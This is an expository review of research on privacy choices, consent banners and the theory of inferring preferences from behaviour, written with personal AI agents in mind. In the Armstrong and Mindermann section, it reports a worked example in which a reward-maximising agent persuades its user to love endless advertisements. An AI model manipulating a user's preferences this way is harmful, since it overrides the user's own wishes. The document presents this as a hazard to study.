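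The clicks still partly reflected users' preferences, since differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between websites. Farronato and colleagues estimate that about 45% of users strongly favour accepting, 18% strongly favour rejecting, and 37% fall in between. An agent could learn which kind of user it has over many banners, provided it also recorded what each banner looked like. Asking the user would help only a little, since people who said they valued privacy highly were 7 percentage points more likely to reject all cookies.

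Few people choose which purposes or companies to allow when they answer a cookie notice. In the study by Nouwens and colleagues, only 17 of 1,280 answers did so. In the study by Farronato and colleagues, 83% of the few people who made such selections allowed cookies for preferences and site functions, while 7% allowed them for choosing and delivering advertisements. Many people who click "accept all" may feel the same way about advertising cookies, but their clicks don't reveal this.

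Fatigue is an obvious possible explanation, and some of the 40 people in the smaller study blamed it. Farronato and colleagues tested it by showing half their participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour. This difference had no significant effect on their choices, but everyone had already answered about 20 banners on the assigned sites, so both groups may have been equally tired of them. People did close banners more often as the days went by. In the researchers' model, closing the window had become more attractive than clicking "reject" by the third day.

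Participants also spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each plain banner during ordinary browsing. At 53 websites a week and an hourly wage of $36, that time is worth about $4 a week if every site has a banner. Given the choice, 62.4% preferred a single browser setting to answering each site separately. A personal agent could save its user the same time, but it would need a better source of instructions than the user's past clicks on banners.

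### Which presentation counts

Random assignment establishes that presentation changes choices, but not which presentation leads people to choose what they want. The gift card results are consistent with a true preference for the anonymous card among 52% of shoppers, 10% or something in between. The groups without a starting card look more neutral, but the sheet had to describe one of the cards first. Each shopper chose only once, so the table also can't show what any particular shopper would have done under another arrangement.

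Consent banners are a practical example of this difficulty, because two designs that both seem fair produce very different answers. One leaves every box empty until the visitor ticks it, in line with European law, which does not accept pre-ticked boxes as consent. In the German experiment, almost no one accepted everything with this design. The other puts "accept all" and "reject all" side by side, and in the American experiment more than 60% accepted. Differences in country, website and date between the studies can hardly explain a gap of that size.

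Farronato and colleagues treat choices on the plain banner as their measure of what people want. They calculate that the best banner would show all the options and count a closed window as acceptance, mostly because most people choose to accept. This would be worth about $0.60 per user per week compared with current American practice. Lin (2026), in a later version of *Designing Consent*, reports that privacy attitudes were similar in a separate American sample and a European one, so the estimate may apply beyond the original participants. But if Farronato and colleagues had used choices on the empty boxes as their measure, almost nobody would have counted as wanting every cookie, and the same reasoning would probably have favoured treating a closed window as refusal.

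There is a decent case for the plain banner, because once every option took a single click, changing the order and colour of the options made little difference. But people may still choose consistently out of habit. Of the people who had accepted cookies, 21.9% explained that it was easier or more convenient. Deciding whether that is a good reason or a mistake requires a *normative assumption*, an assumption about which choices count as mistakes, and more data on clicks cannot provide one.

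An agent has to make such an assumption whenever it picks its own defaults. Suppose it switches tracking off and asks the user to confirm. Many users will confirm, including many who would also have confirmed if the agent had switched tracking on. If the agent counts each confirmation as a preference, it will become increasingly certain of a setting it chose itself. Acquisti and colleagues suspect that people can get caught in a similar circle, where those who feel they have little privacy value it less, accept money for their data more readily, and end up with even less privacy.

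## Experiments on why words and choices diverge

Whether an agent should treat a click as a mistake depends partly on why the user clicked. A user who accepts tracking to read an article may have understood the risk and given in to temptation, or may not have known how large the risk was. The gift-card and MIT experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Temptation and uncertainty

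Acquisti (2004), in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, set out the temptation account with a formula from the economics of self-control. A person adds up what an action brings now and what it brings later, but multiplies everything later by a number β (beta) between 0 and 1:

value today = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit or cost today, u₁ is that in the next period, and so on. The full formula also discounts later periods at a constant rate, but Acquisti omits this discount from the worked examples. In those examples, someone with a β of 1 weighs all periods equally, while someone with a β of ½ gives every later period half the weight of today.

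Suppose that protecting some data costs c and that leaving it unprotected brings an expected harm h later. When a person answers a survey about buying protection next month, both amounts lie in the future, so β shrinks both equally and the person wants protection whenever c is less than h. When next month comes, the cost is immediate but the harm is still in the future, so the person pays only if c is less than βh. If c is between βh and h, the person will honestly say they want protection and then fail to buy it, even though their view of the risk has not changed.

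In one of Acquisti's examples, protection costs 5 in the first period, 6 in the second and 8 in the third. Going without it in those periods brings an expected harm of 7, 9 or 15 one period later. Someone with a β of 1 pays 5 immediately. Someone with a β of ½ halves those harms to 3.5, 4.5 and 7.5, each less than the cost of protection in that period, so they keep delaying until they face the harm of 15. Economists call this person naive if they don't expect to keep delaying. A sophisticated person with the same β foresees the delay and pays 6 in the second period, which is still later than they should.

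A sophisticated person would therefore value a way to bind themselves in advance, and might pay for one.

Cofone defends the uncertainty account, in which people value privacy steadily but cannot judge how likely or serious the harm will be. Cofone first shows that unknown risk can change people's minds without any temptation. Suppose a business that might go bankrupt offers you $100 now or $150 in a year. If you don't know how sound the business is, the first few months are the most worrying, because surviving them would be some reason to trust it. You might sensibly take the $100. If both payments were three months later, it might be just as sensible to wait for the $150, since the choice would only matter if the business had survived those three months.

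Extending the explanation from money to privacy is less certain. In the money example, the uncertain event is losing a reward, while in privacy it is suffering a harm. Cofone argues that people give a vague and distant harm little weight compared with a hassle today. But someone who doesn't know the odds could just as easily assume the worst and refuse, so the explanation works only if people also lean towards optimism.

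The two accounts make different predictions about what people will pay for. People who know they are prone to temptation should pay to decide early, while people who know they lack information should pay to decide later, once they have learned more. People who recognise neither problem should not pay for either option. Both causes can also operate at once, and Acquisti lists incomplete information and self-control as separate obstacles.

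### Paying to decide now or later

Cofone tested these predictions in an experiment published in January 2026. After a short survey about coffee, 357 Americans could choose a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let the researcher publish their name and favourite drink on a website. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with more details about the site. Everyone's voucher was due at the same time, whenever they decided.

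For one group, deciding later cost nothing. A second group lost $1 from either voucher if they decided later, and a third lost $1 if they decided now.

| Group | $1 lower if they decided | Privacy voucher now | Disclosure voucher now | Decided later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (119 people) | Neither | 30 (25.2%) | 63 (52.9%) | 26 (21.8%) |
| Treatment 1 (118 people) | Later | 24 (20.3%) | 77 (65.3%) | 17 (14.4%) |
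| Treatment 2 (120 people) | Now | 12 (10.0%) | 35 (29.2%) | 73 (60.8%) |

Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty is therefore the main reason they discount future privacy. Cofone bases this on two comparisons. First, 14.4% gave up $1 to decide later, while 10% gave up $1 to lock in the privacy voucher. Second, charging for an early decision raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging for a late decision lowered it by only 7, which was not statistically significant.

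The 39-point jump is weak evidence of a taste for flexibility, because people who did not care when they decided would also have waited to get the extra $1. When deciding immediately cost $1, waiting made either voucher worth $1 more. Someone already certain that they wanted the privacy voucher could get $5 instead of $4 by answering one more email. The survey also presented the difference as a bonus, telling this group that the vouchers would "increase to $5 and $7" if they waited.

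Comparing 39 points with 7 is also unfair, because only 21.8% of the control group waited, so the share who waited could not have fallen by more than 21.8 points. Proportionally, the charge on waiting reduced waiting by about a third, and the charge on deciding now reduced immediate decisions by half.

The direct comparison between 14.4% and 10% avoids this problem, but one group had 17 people and the other had 12. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Cofone acknowledges that the numbers are small.

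Another 35 people gave up $1 to decide now but chose disclosure, so they cannot have been protecting themselves from a later temptation to disclose. Perhaps they wanted to finish the survey, or did not trust the second email to arrive. Some of the 12 who chose privacy may have had the same reasons, so even 10% could overstate the demand for commitment. In total, 47 of 120 people paid to decide now, and 17 of 118 paid to decide later.

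Weak demand for commitment would not rule out temptation anyway. The vouchers were due a week after the second decision, so neither decision offered an immediate reward. In Acquisti's formula, β would therefore shrink the extra $2 and the loss of privacy equally in both decisions, and a person prone to temptation would have had little reason to commit.

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, points out that even people who face temptation rarely pay to restrict themselves. Laibson modelled someone with a β of 0.7 who keeps putting off a task that requires effort equivalent to $20 on an average day. Committing to a deadline prevents delay, but it may force them to do the task on an unusually busy day. If the commitment cost $5, it was worth having in very few cases. People who underestimated their own weakness wanted it even less. The $1 charge in Cofone's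 experiment was a fifth of the value of the privacy voucher.

The uncertainty was also mild. Cofone chose harmless information, and the follow-up email said only that the site would list names and drinks and had no direct link to any company's website. Someone who accepts tracking has far more to find out, such as which companies will buy their browsing record. When waiting was free, 78% of people still decided immediately, though Cofone argues that returning to the question a week later is a nuisance in itself.

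The published materials also contain a discrepancy, in that the opening text promises a $6 or $9 gift card and the control group's follow-up email offers those amounts again. The email came too late to affect the choices in the table. The experiment is compatible with either account, and also with many people simply wanting $7 more than they minded strangers knowing their coffee preferences. A better test would deliver the voucher as soon as people made the second decision, and would ask for information that could hurt them.

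### When people do not know the odds

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) varied the uncertainty itself. They had 610 people choose between two baskets of products in a simulated online shop. The standard basket was worth 20 coins and a basket personalised by an AI system was worth 35, with 50 coins to the dollar. To get the personalised basket, participants had to submit personal data, which might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins.

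Half the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%. The other half knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. Some people submitted their age, gender and income range, and others submitted the results of tests of their patience and their attitudes to risk and to sharing. A neutral group submitted the demographic data but faced no leak. A lottery with the same odds decided whether they would pay the 30 coins. Any difference between this group and the others should reflect dislike of the leak itself and not the money at stake.

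When people knew the odds, about 50% of each group chose personalisation, so the threat of a leak made no measurable difference. When they did not know the odds, 56% chose it in the neutral group, 42% when the test results might leak and 34% when the demographic data might leak. The difference between 42% and 34% could easily be due to chance.

Dislike of unknown odds cannot explain this pattern, because the neutral group faced the same unknown odds and was not deterred. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people assumed the worst about leaks. At a 30% risk of a leak, personalisation is worth 26 coins on average and the standard basket is worth 20, so someone would turn personalisation down only if avoiding that risk were worth at least 6 coins (12 cents) to them. At a 50% risk, both are worth 20 coins, so even a slight dislike of leaks is enough reason to turn it down.

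Not knowing the risk made people share less, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Cofone's account. The reason may be that Erlei and colleagues spelled out the uncertainty and made participants pass a comprehension test about it, whereas a person clicking through a website can forget that there is any risk, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The leak also had a single, known price, unlike most real leaks. Each group had only about 100 people, and Erlei and colleagues note that the study may have been too small to measure moderate differences between the effects of known and unknown odds.

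Participants could then bid between 0 and 30 coins for a privacy label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. Under this rule, participants did best by bidding what the label was worth to them. The personalised basket was worth only 15 coins more than the standard one, so nobody interested only in the payoff should have bid more than 15. Participants who had chosen personalisation despite the risk of a leak should also have bid less than those who had refused it. Instead, they bid more, averaging 17.7 coins compared with 13.6.

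Erlei and colleagues may be right to take this as a sign that people will pay well for certainty about privacy, but the neutral group bid about as much to avoid the lottery, so most of the demand was not specific to privacy. The best bid of 15 was also the midpoint of the scale, which a confused bidder might well choose.

The bids became more informative once people learned what had happened. People whose test results had leaked raised their bids by 3.65 coins on average, and people whose demographic data had leaked raised theirs by 2.86. People who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs, even though the financial loss was the same, so the leak itself seems to have mattered more to people after it happened.

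### Choosing not to know

The uncertainty account assumes that people would use better information if they had it. Svirsky (2019), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, found that many prefer not to look at such information. Online workers about to take a survey on health and finances could earn 50 cents more by linking it to their Facebook profile. When the offer stated this plainly, about 64% refused. Another group saw two bonuses, one 50 cents larger, and had to click a button to learn which one required linking their profile. The click was free and instant, but 58% did not click, and only 40% ended up refusing to share their data for 50 cents.

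Temptation alone does not explain the difference, because both groups could gain the same 50 cents at the same time. People were also not just too lazy to click, because they did not avoid the information in the same way when the button hid only a second sum of money.

The study happened to overlap with the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook data. In an earlier draft of *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, Svirsky (2018) reports that the share who kept their profile private behind the button rose from 40% to 58% at the height of the scandal and fell back to 46% forty days later. Answers to the plainly stated offer barely changed. The news seems to have made people more willing to look without making them value privacy more.

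### What each cause would mean for an agent

If temptation is the cause, the user already knows enough about the risks, so explaining them again will not help much, but commitments and cooling-off periods might. The user could tell the agent in advance to refuse tracking on news sites, and the agent could then wait until the next day to act on any request to reverse that rule. Setting such a rule takes one sentence, and Laibson expects people to be more willing to adopt commitments that are free or nearly free. A naive user would not think to ask for a commitment, so the agent would have to offer it, perhaps after noticing that the user often accepts tracking and withdraws consent the same evening. The rule would also sometimes block an article that the user has good reason to want immediately.

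An uncertain user gains nothing from a delay unless new information arrives during it. For this user, Cofone recommends clearer information and the ability to revise earlier disclosures. An agent could tell the user who would receive the browsing record, grant permission for a week instead of indefinitely, and ask again if the site starts selling the data. Bids changed after the leaks, which is a reason to review permissions later, although a review cannot recall copies that a company has already passed on. Where the agent cannot undo a disclosure, it should share less initially.

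How the agent describes the risk will affect the user's answer. A user may refuse if told that the chance of a leak is "between 10% and 50%" but accept if told it is "about 30%". If the agent does not know the odds, it should still say so, but it should not treat a refusal as a precise measure of how much the user values privacy. A link to the details will do little for a user who avoids looking at them, so the agent should put the main consequence next to the reward.

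An agent deals with the same person repeatedly, so it has a better chance than a one-off experiment of telling these causes apart. If a user refuses tracking when asked a day ahead but accepts it in the moment, with the same information, they are probably tempted. A user who changes their answer after learning where the data goes was probably uncertain.

If the user does neither, the agent has little reason to overrule the choice, whatever they once said in a survey. It can still check whether the user's choices are consistent. In an experiment in *Revealed Privacy Preferences* (2025), 63% of people were consistent when trading one kind of personal information against another, but only a third stayed consistent when they also had to put a price on it. Those who were inconsistent in the simple trades also made much costlier reversals when money was involved. An agent could therefore start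 with simple choices, such as whether the user would rather share their location or their contacts, before relying on any choice that involves a discount.

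## Formal theory of what choices can reveal

An agent that knows why its user clicks "accept" still needs a rule for inferring a reward function from those clicks. The usual rule assumes that people mostly choose what they prefer but sometimes make mistakes.

### The noisy-choice model

In this model, the chance that a person picks option a is

P(a) = exp(λR(a)) / [exp(λR(a)) + exp(λR(b)) + …]

Here R(a) is the reward from option a, and the bottom line adds up the same term for every option on offer. The number λ (lambda) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high λ they almost always choose the best. Researchers call such a person "Boltzmann-rational", after the physicist whose formula has the same shape. With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which developers commonly fit to raters' comparisons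 in RLHF:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[R(a) − R(b)]))

An agent can use this model in reverse to infer rewards from choices. With λ set to 1, a person who picks a over b half the time gets the same reward from both. If they pick a 73% of the time, its reward is 1 higher than b's, and if they pick it 88% of the time, its reward is 2 higher.

The model allows only random mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in reward between the options grows. A default, however, pushes people in one direction. Suppose a user reads one tracking request in five, accepts 30% of those, and leaves the rest at the default. On sites with tracking on by default, the user accepts 86% of requests, and the model estimates that the reward for accepting is 1.8 above the reward for refusing. On sites with tracking off by default, the same user accepts 6%, and the model estimates that accepting is 2.8 below refusing.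 The requests the user read imply that accepting is 0.8 below refusing. After 10,000 requests with tracking on, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.76 to 1.87, so the agent is almost certain of a preference for accepting tracking that the user does not have.

The same mistake can be measured in dollars using the gift cards at the shopping mall. Suppose that every shopper is the same noisy chooser and values anonymity at v dollars. The log odds of taking the $10 anonymous card over the $12 identified one are λ(v − 2). For shoppers who could have both anonymity and the larger sum, the log odds of taking the anonymous card are λ(v + 2). Comparing these shoppers with those who had no starting card gives a λ between 0.85 and 1.03. If λ is 1, shoppers who started with the anonymous card value anonymity at $2.08. Those who started with the identified card value it at minus 23 cents, which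 implies that they would pay to let researchers see their purchases.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reports that models of noisy choice, which treat mistakes as random, explain several data sets better than models of perfect rationality, but that they become inaccurate when people repeatedly err in the same direction. A developer could add terms for influences such as haste or a tendency to accept the default, but the agent would then have to estimate both what the user wants and how those wants lead to clicks. The paper investigates whether behaviour could ever determine both.

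### Why behaviour cannot settle what a person wants

They describe a person's behaviour as a *policy*, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. Between the two stands a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skill, haste and bias:

policy = planner(reward function)

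Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so further observation cannot help. The agent only has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy.

Any reward function can fit a person's choices, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the person's policy. For example, if a user refuses tracking when "refuse" is next to "accept" but accepts it when "refuse" is hidden behind a menu, at least four explanations fit every click.

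| Planner | Reward function | What the clicks would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for each click the user made, 0 for the alternatives | The user wants tracking only on sites that make refusing harder |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for each click the user made, 0 for the alternatives | The user picks the outcome they like least every time |
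| Indifferent: produces the same clicks for any reward | 0 for everything | The user has no preferences, and the clicks are reflexes |
| Effort-averse: picks the best option on the first page | Refusing is better than accepting on every site | The user wants privacy but will not search a menu for it |

The clicks give no reason to prefer the last explanation, though most people would choose it. Choosing the wrong explanation can matter a lot, because an agent with the wrong reward function will pursue the wrong things. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm as *regret*, the value a person loses because the agent did not follow the best possible plan. Whatever the agent does, its regret would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

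Scientists face a similar problem because many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not solve the problem here. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its *Kolmogorov complexity*). Running a planner on its reward function gives the policy, so adding a line or two to a program for the pair turns it into a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs all come close to this minimum, because each adds only a few lines to the policy's program. For the rational pair, those lines check whether an action matches the policy, award it 1 if it does, and pick the action with the highest score.

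A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that the order of questions can change how a person judges their own values. Any judgment about a person's mistakes therefore seems to contain information that is not in the policy. The argument is plausible, but they offer it only as a conjecture.

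Their result about opposites does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, the policy stays the same and the program grows by about two minus signs. So even if the realistic pair of planner and reward had one of the shortest programs, we could not use simplicity to tell a user who wants privacy from one who wants the opposite.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic pair takes a single character. The proofs apply to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help.

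Developers rule out the anti-rational planner because of what they already believe about people, and they need the same kind of belief to choose between the rational and effort-averse explanations. That choice is much less obvious, and it determines whether the agent accepts tracking on the next site that hides the "refuse" button.

### Which assumptions could fill the gap

People constantly judge what others want and which of their choices are mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation, and hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, would let a machine infer what a person wants.

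Some researchers assume that they know which biases matter. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, modeled short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue the present, then inferred people's biases and preferences together. This can work if the list of biases is right. An anonymous 2019 conference submission starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a person who makes systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this method a promising first try. It assumes that people are roughly rational, which may be false for someone who answers most tracking requests without reading them.

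Researchers can also learn the planner from tasks where they already know what the person wants. An agent could do this if its user announced they meant to refuse every request that day. Any request they then accepted would count as a mistake, and the agent could learn which layouts cause mistakes. But this works only if the announcement is a better guide to what the user wants than their clicks, which is a normative assumption.

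Researchers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to match his bet. She may want to win money and believe, from her cards, that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the variable names meant what they appeared to mean. For a human Alice, researchers would first have to know what the activity in her brain represents.

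*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), a follow-up, restates the result in terms of information. A planner and reward function together contain more information than the policy, so nobody can recover them from the policy alone. The paper also assumes that anyone who knew both the planner and the policy could work out the reward function, which can be true only if the planner responds to the reward. A user who always keeps the default would behave the same way whatever they wanted, so even a perfect account of how they choose would not reveal their preferences.

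Knowing the reward function would not make an agent safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can change its user's tastes. Suppose it assigns a 2% chance that the new tastes would count as what the user really wanted all along. Leaving the user alone is worth 10 points. Persuading them to love an endless supply of advertisements is worth 9 by their old tastes and 100 by the new ones. The expected value of persuasion is 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 100 = 10.82, so an agent that maximises expected reward will persuade them.

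Armstrong and Mindermann say that an agent *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. Persuading a user to love advertisements might count as overriding, but so would failing to make an imperfect user fully rational. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination. Their definition depends on the outcome, while most complaints about manipulation are also about the means.

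### Choices that survive a change of frame

A more modest approach from economics relies on choices that stay the same when the frame changes. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, say that a person *unambiguously* chooses x over y if, roughly, they never choose y when x is available. This criterion never overrules a choice, and under weak assumptions it never ranks options in a circle. If a user refuses tracking under every layout, the criterion ranks refusing as better for them. If their answer depends on where the "refuse" button is, it ranks neither option above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity.

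An analyst who wants a clearer answer can exclude some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate people, but has to justify each exclusion. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a person who prefers one option a day ahead and the other when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because the person fully appreciates the reward only then. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

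They also offer a test for what counts as a frame, which suits a personal agent well. A feature belongs to the option, not the frame, if it would mean the same thing when someone else made the choice. A car's colour belongs to the option because a red car is still red when another person picks it. The position of the "refuse" button affects only whoever answers the request, so it belongs to the frame. The list of companies that receive the data belongs to the option, because it matters to the user even if the agent answers.

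A practical difficulty is that researchers usually see each person under only one frame. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, show what they can still learn about a group. Their basic method needs four assumptions:

- The frame does not change what people want.
- People meet one frame or the other at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
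- Nobody defies the frame by choosing an option only when the frame favours the alternative.

The method can be applied to the two groups in the gift card experiment that were given a starting card, although the experiment was not designed for this purpose. Among shoppers who started with the identified card, 9.7% swapped it for the anonymous one. If nobody defies the frame, these shoppers would also have kept an anonymous card, so 9.7% choose anonymity from either starting point. Among those who started with the anonymous card, 47.9% swapped it for the identified one, and under the same assumption they would never choose anonymity. The remaining 42.4% keep whichever card they are given.

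The share of shoppers who prefer anonymity is 9.7% if everyone who keeps their first card prefers the $12 card, and 52.1% if they all prefer the anonymous card. The data cannot narrow this range without more assumptions. But they do give an exact share for the 57.6% who choose consistently, of whom 16.8% (9.7 / 57.6) prefer anonymity. Sampling error adds uncertainty, because the 9.7% represents only six people. Including 95% confidence intervals for the two percentages would widen the range to about 5% to 63%.

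Some shoppers may have defied the frame, perhaps because they distrusted any card a stranger handed them. Goldin and Reck also derive limits that allow for this. For the gift cards, between 0% and 61.8% of all shoppers could prefer anonymity, as could at most 16.8% of consistent choosers.

The assumption that consistent choosers pick what they prefer is harder to check. If $2 now was tempting whichever card a shopper held, or if few shoppers understood what a record of their purchases could reveal, some of the 47.9% made the same mistake under both frames. Goldin and Reck warn that their method would count such a mistake as a preference. The method can remove the effect of a frame that researchers have varied, but not a bias present under every frame.

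The agent can apply the same method to a single user by counting requests instead of people. The user who reads one request in five accepts 86% of requests with tracking on by default and 6% with it off. This suggests that they would accept 6% of requests and refuse 14% whatever the default, and follow the default on the other 80%. Of the 20% they would answer the same way under either default, they accept 6 out of 20, or 30%, which matches how often they accept the requests they read. The noisy-choice model missed this rate in both settings. But the method requires sites to vary their defaults at random, and real sites choose them deliberately. If the sites that share the most data are also the most likely to have tracking on, the calculation will confound the effect of the default with that of the request's content.

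### What it takes to go further

The other 42.4% of shoppers keep their first card. To say what they want, a researcher has to know how preferences are related to sensitivity to the frame. If the two are unrelated, which is the simplest case, 16.8% of all shoppers prefer anonymity. If the shoppers who keep their first card are instead evenly split, the share is 30.9%.

Goldin and Reck think that consistency and preferences will often be related. If attentive people choose more consistently and also care more about privacy, the consistent choosers will value privacy more than other shoppers do. If people override a default only when they care enough to justify the effort, the consistent choosers will be those with the strongest preferences. Shoppers with a mild preference for anonymity would then be among those who follow the frame, and 16.8% could be too low. In the pension data that Goldin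 and Reck analysed, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolment, so the consistent employees were not representative of the rest.

Researchers can try to correct for such differences by estimating preferences among the consistent choosers of each age or level of education, for example, and applying each estimate to similar people who follow the frame. Age could matter for the gift cards, because Acquisti and colleagues found that older shoppers who started with a card were more likely to end up with the anonymous one. The correction works only if, within each age group, shoppers who follow the frame want the same things as consistent choosers.

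Goldin and Reck also suggest changing how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want. Researchers might ask a random half of shoppers to memorise a ten-digit number before choosing. Those shoppers would probably keep their first card more often than the others, and researchers could use the difference to infer the preferences of the people whom the distraction affected. They could not directly infer the preferences of people who keep their first card even without the distraction.

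Assuming a complete model of how defaults work yields a single answer, but the answer depends on which model is assumed. One model adds to the noisy-choice formula a fixed bonus for whichever card the shopper starts with. Fitted to the same two groups, it implies that 25.5% would choose anonymity if there were no starting card, compared with 16.8% among the consistent choosers. For the user who reads one request in five, it gives an acceptance rate of 38.5% instead of 30%. This model fits the observed percentages as well as the one in which people either follow the default or ignore it.

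### When more use means less benefit

Many systems learn from how long people use them as well as from what they pick. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) wanted to show that a platform could harm its users even without a profit motive. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, they modelled a platform whose owners want to make users happy but can see only how long each visit lasts.

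In the model, each user has two selves. "System 2" thinks ahead and decides whether to visit. It gains an average value v from each item it still wants to see, and each item costs it W, the value of doing something else with the time. After each item, there is a probability q that it wants another. "System 1" is impulsive. With probability p, an item hooks it and the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Once system 2 has had enough, the visit continues until an item fails to hook system 1. If the user visits at all, the averages are

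items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items system 2 wanted, and the second part covers the extra items, which make the visit longer and reduce its value. In the following examples, v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items seen | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
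| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 0.86 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Hooks the user more often | 0.67 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Hooks the user even more often | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Both changes that lead to seven items look equally successful to the platform, but one raises the value of a visit by 1 and the other lowers it by 2. If the platform makes its content even harder to leave, the user foresees a visit with a net value of −0.5 and stays away. In this example, visits are longest when p is just over 0.71, where their net value to the user is zero. The model therefore offers an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

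Content that hooks people can still be good for them, because they may also enjoy it more. Suppose that v rises from 1.5 by the same amount as p. The user then benefits most when p is about 0.55 and a visit lasts 6.2 items. Visits are longest, at 11.9 items, when p is about 0.87, but they then give the user no net value. Until p reaches about 0.55, longer visits are a sign that the user is better off. Engagement can also be misleading when p does not change, for example if a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have taught the user the same thing.

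Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that could distinguish good engagement from bad:

- **Surveys after a visit.** If satisfaction falls as visits get longer, the content is probably holding people against their wishes.
- **Regretted time.** Users can say how long they meant to stay. In the model, the average excess is p/(1 − p) items, which reveals p.
- **The number of active users.** Longer visits by fewer people suggest that some users have decided to stay away.
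- **Breaks and autoplay.** If many users leave as soon as a break interrupts them, system 1 was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip probably has the higher p.

Some of these tests can fail even within the model. In the example where p is 0.67, satisfaction rises with visit length beyond about six items, because system 2 wanted most of the longest visits. A platform that compared only long visits could therefore miss the harm. Comparing average satisfaction before and after the change in content would work better. Minimising regretted time would not be a sensible goal, because someone who never visits has no regretted time.

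Kleinberg and colleagues did not test the model on real users, and they assume that a user's tastes stay fixed. They also make the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the user's actual preferences, and some critics doubt that people have such an inner rational self. But the model shows that a personal agent should not judge itself by how often its user replies, because an agent that resolved a question in one message would look worse than one that needed seven.

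### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) call this difficulty an *inversion problem*, which arises whenever a system must infer something about a person's mind from data that contain only behaviour. Their example is a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner used to keep a few small bags of crisps as a compromise with themselves. Because the crisps disappear quickly, the pantry replaces them with large bags. The order accurately predicts what the owner will eat, but it leads them to eat more than they want to.

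More data would improve the pantry's predictions but would not reveal which foods its owner regrets. *The Inversion Problem* compares inferring preferences from behavior to sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return. That time reveals the distance to an object only because physicists know how fast sound travels through water. Similarly, an algorithm needs a model of what leads people to click before it can infer their preferences from their clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of model a planner.

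The problem also affects systems that learn from experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues know of no algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses that takes fatigue into account. The training data typically don't include how long the radiologist had been working. An agent that records its user's clicks but not the time of day is missing the same kind of evidence.

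Search engines have solved a small inversion problem. People tend to click results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this habit by tracking eye movements, and developers then adjusted their rankings to allow for it. The wallet list at MIT had a similar order effect. An agent could give less weight to a choice when the chosen option came first, even if it didn't understand everything else about its user.

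*The Inversion Problem* recommends comparing behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. A click can be automatic, while finishing an article or writing a comment is usually more deliberate. When these behaviours conflict, the system should be less sure that the clicks show what the person wants. The paper cites a supporting audit of Facebook, in which automatic choices seemed to produce more biased recommendations than deliberate ones. But even the most deliberate behaviour in the data may be biased. To estimate what people would choose with more thought, researchers need to know whether the bias would keep shrinking at the same rate, and the data cannot show this.

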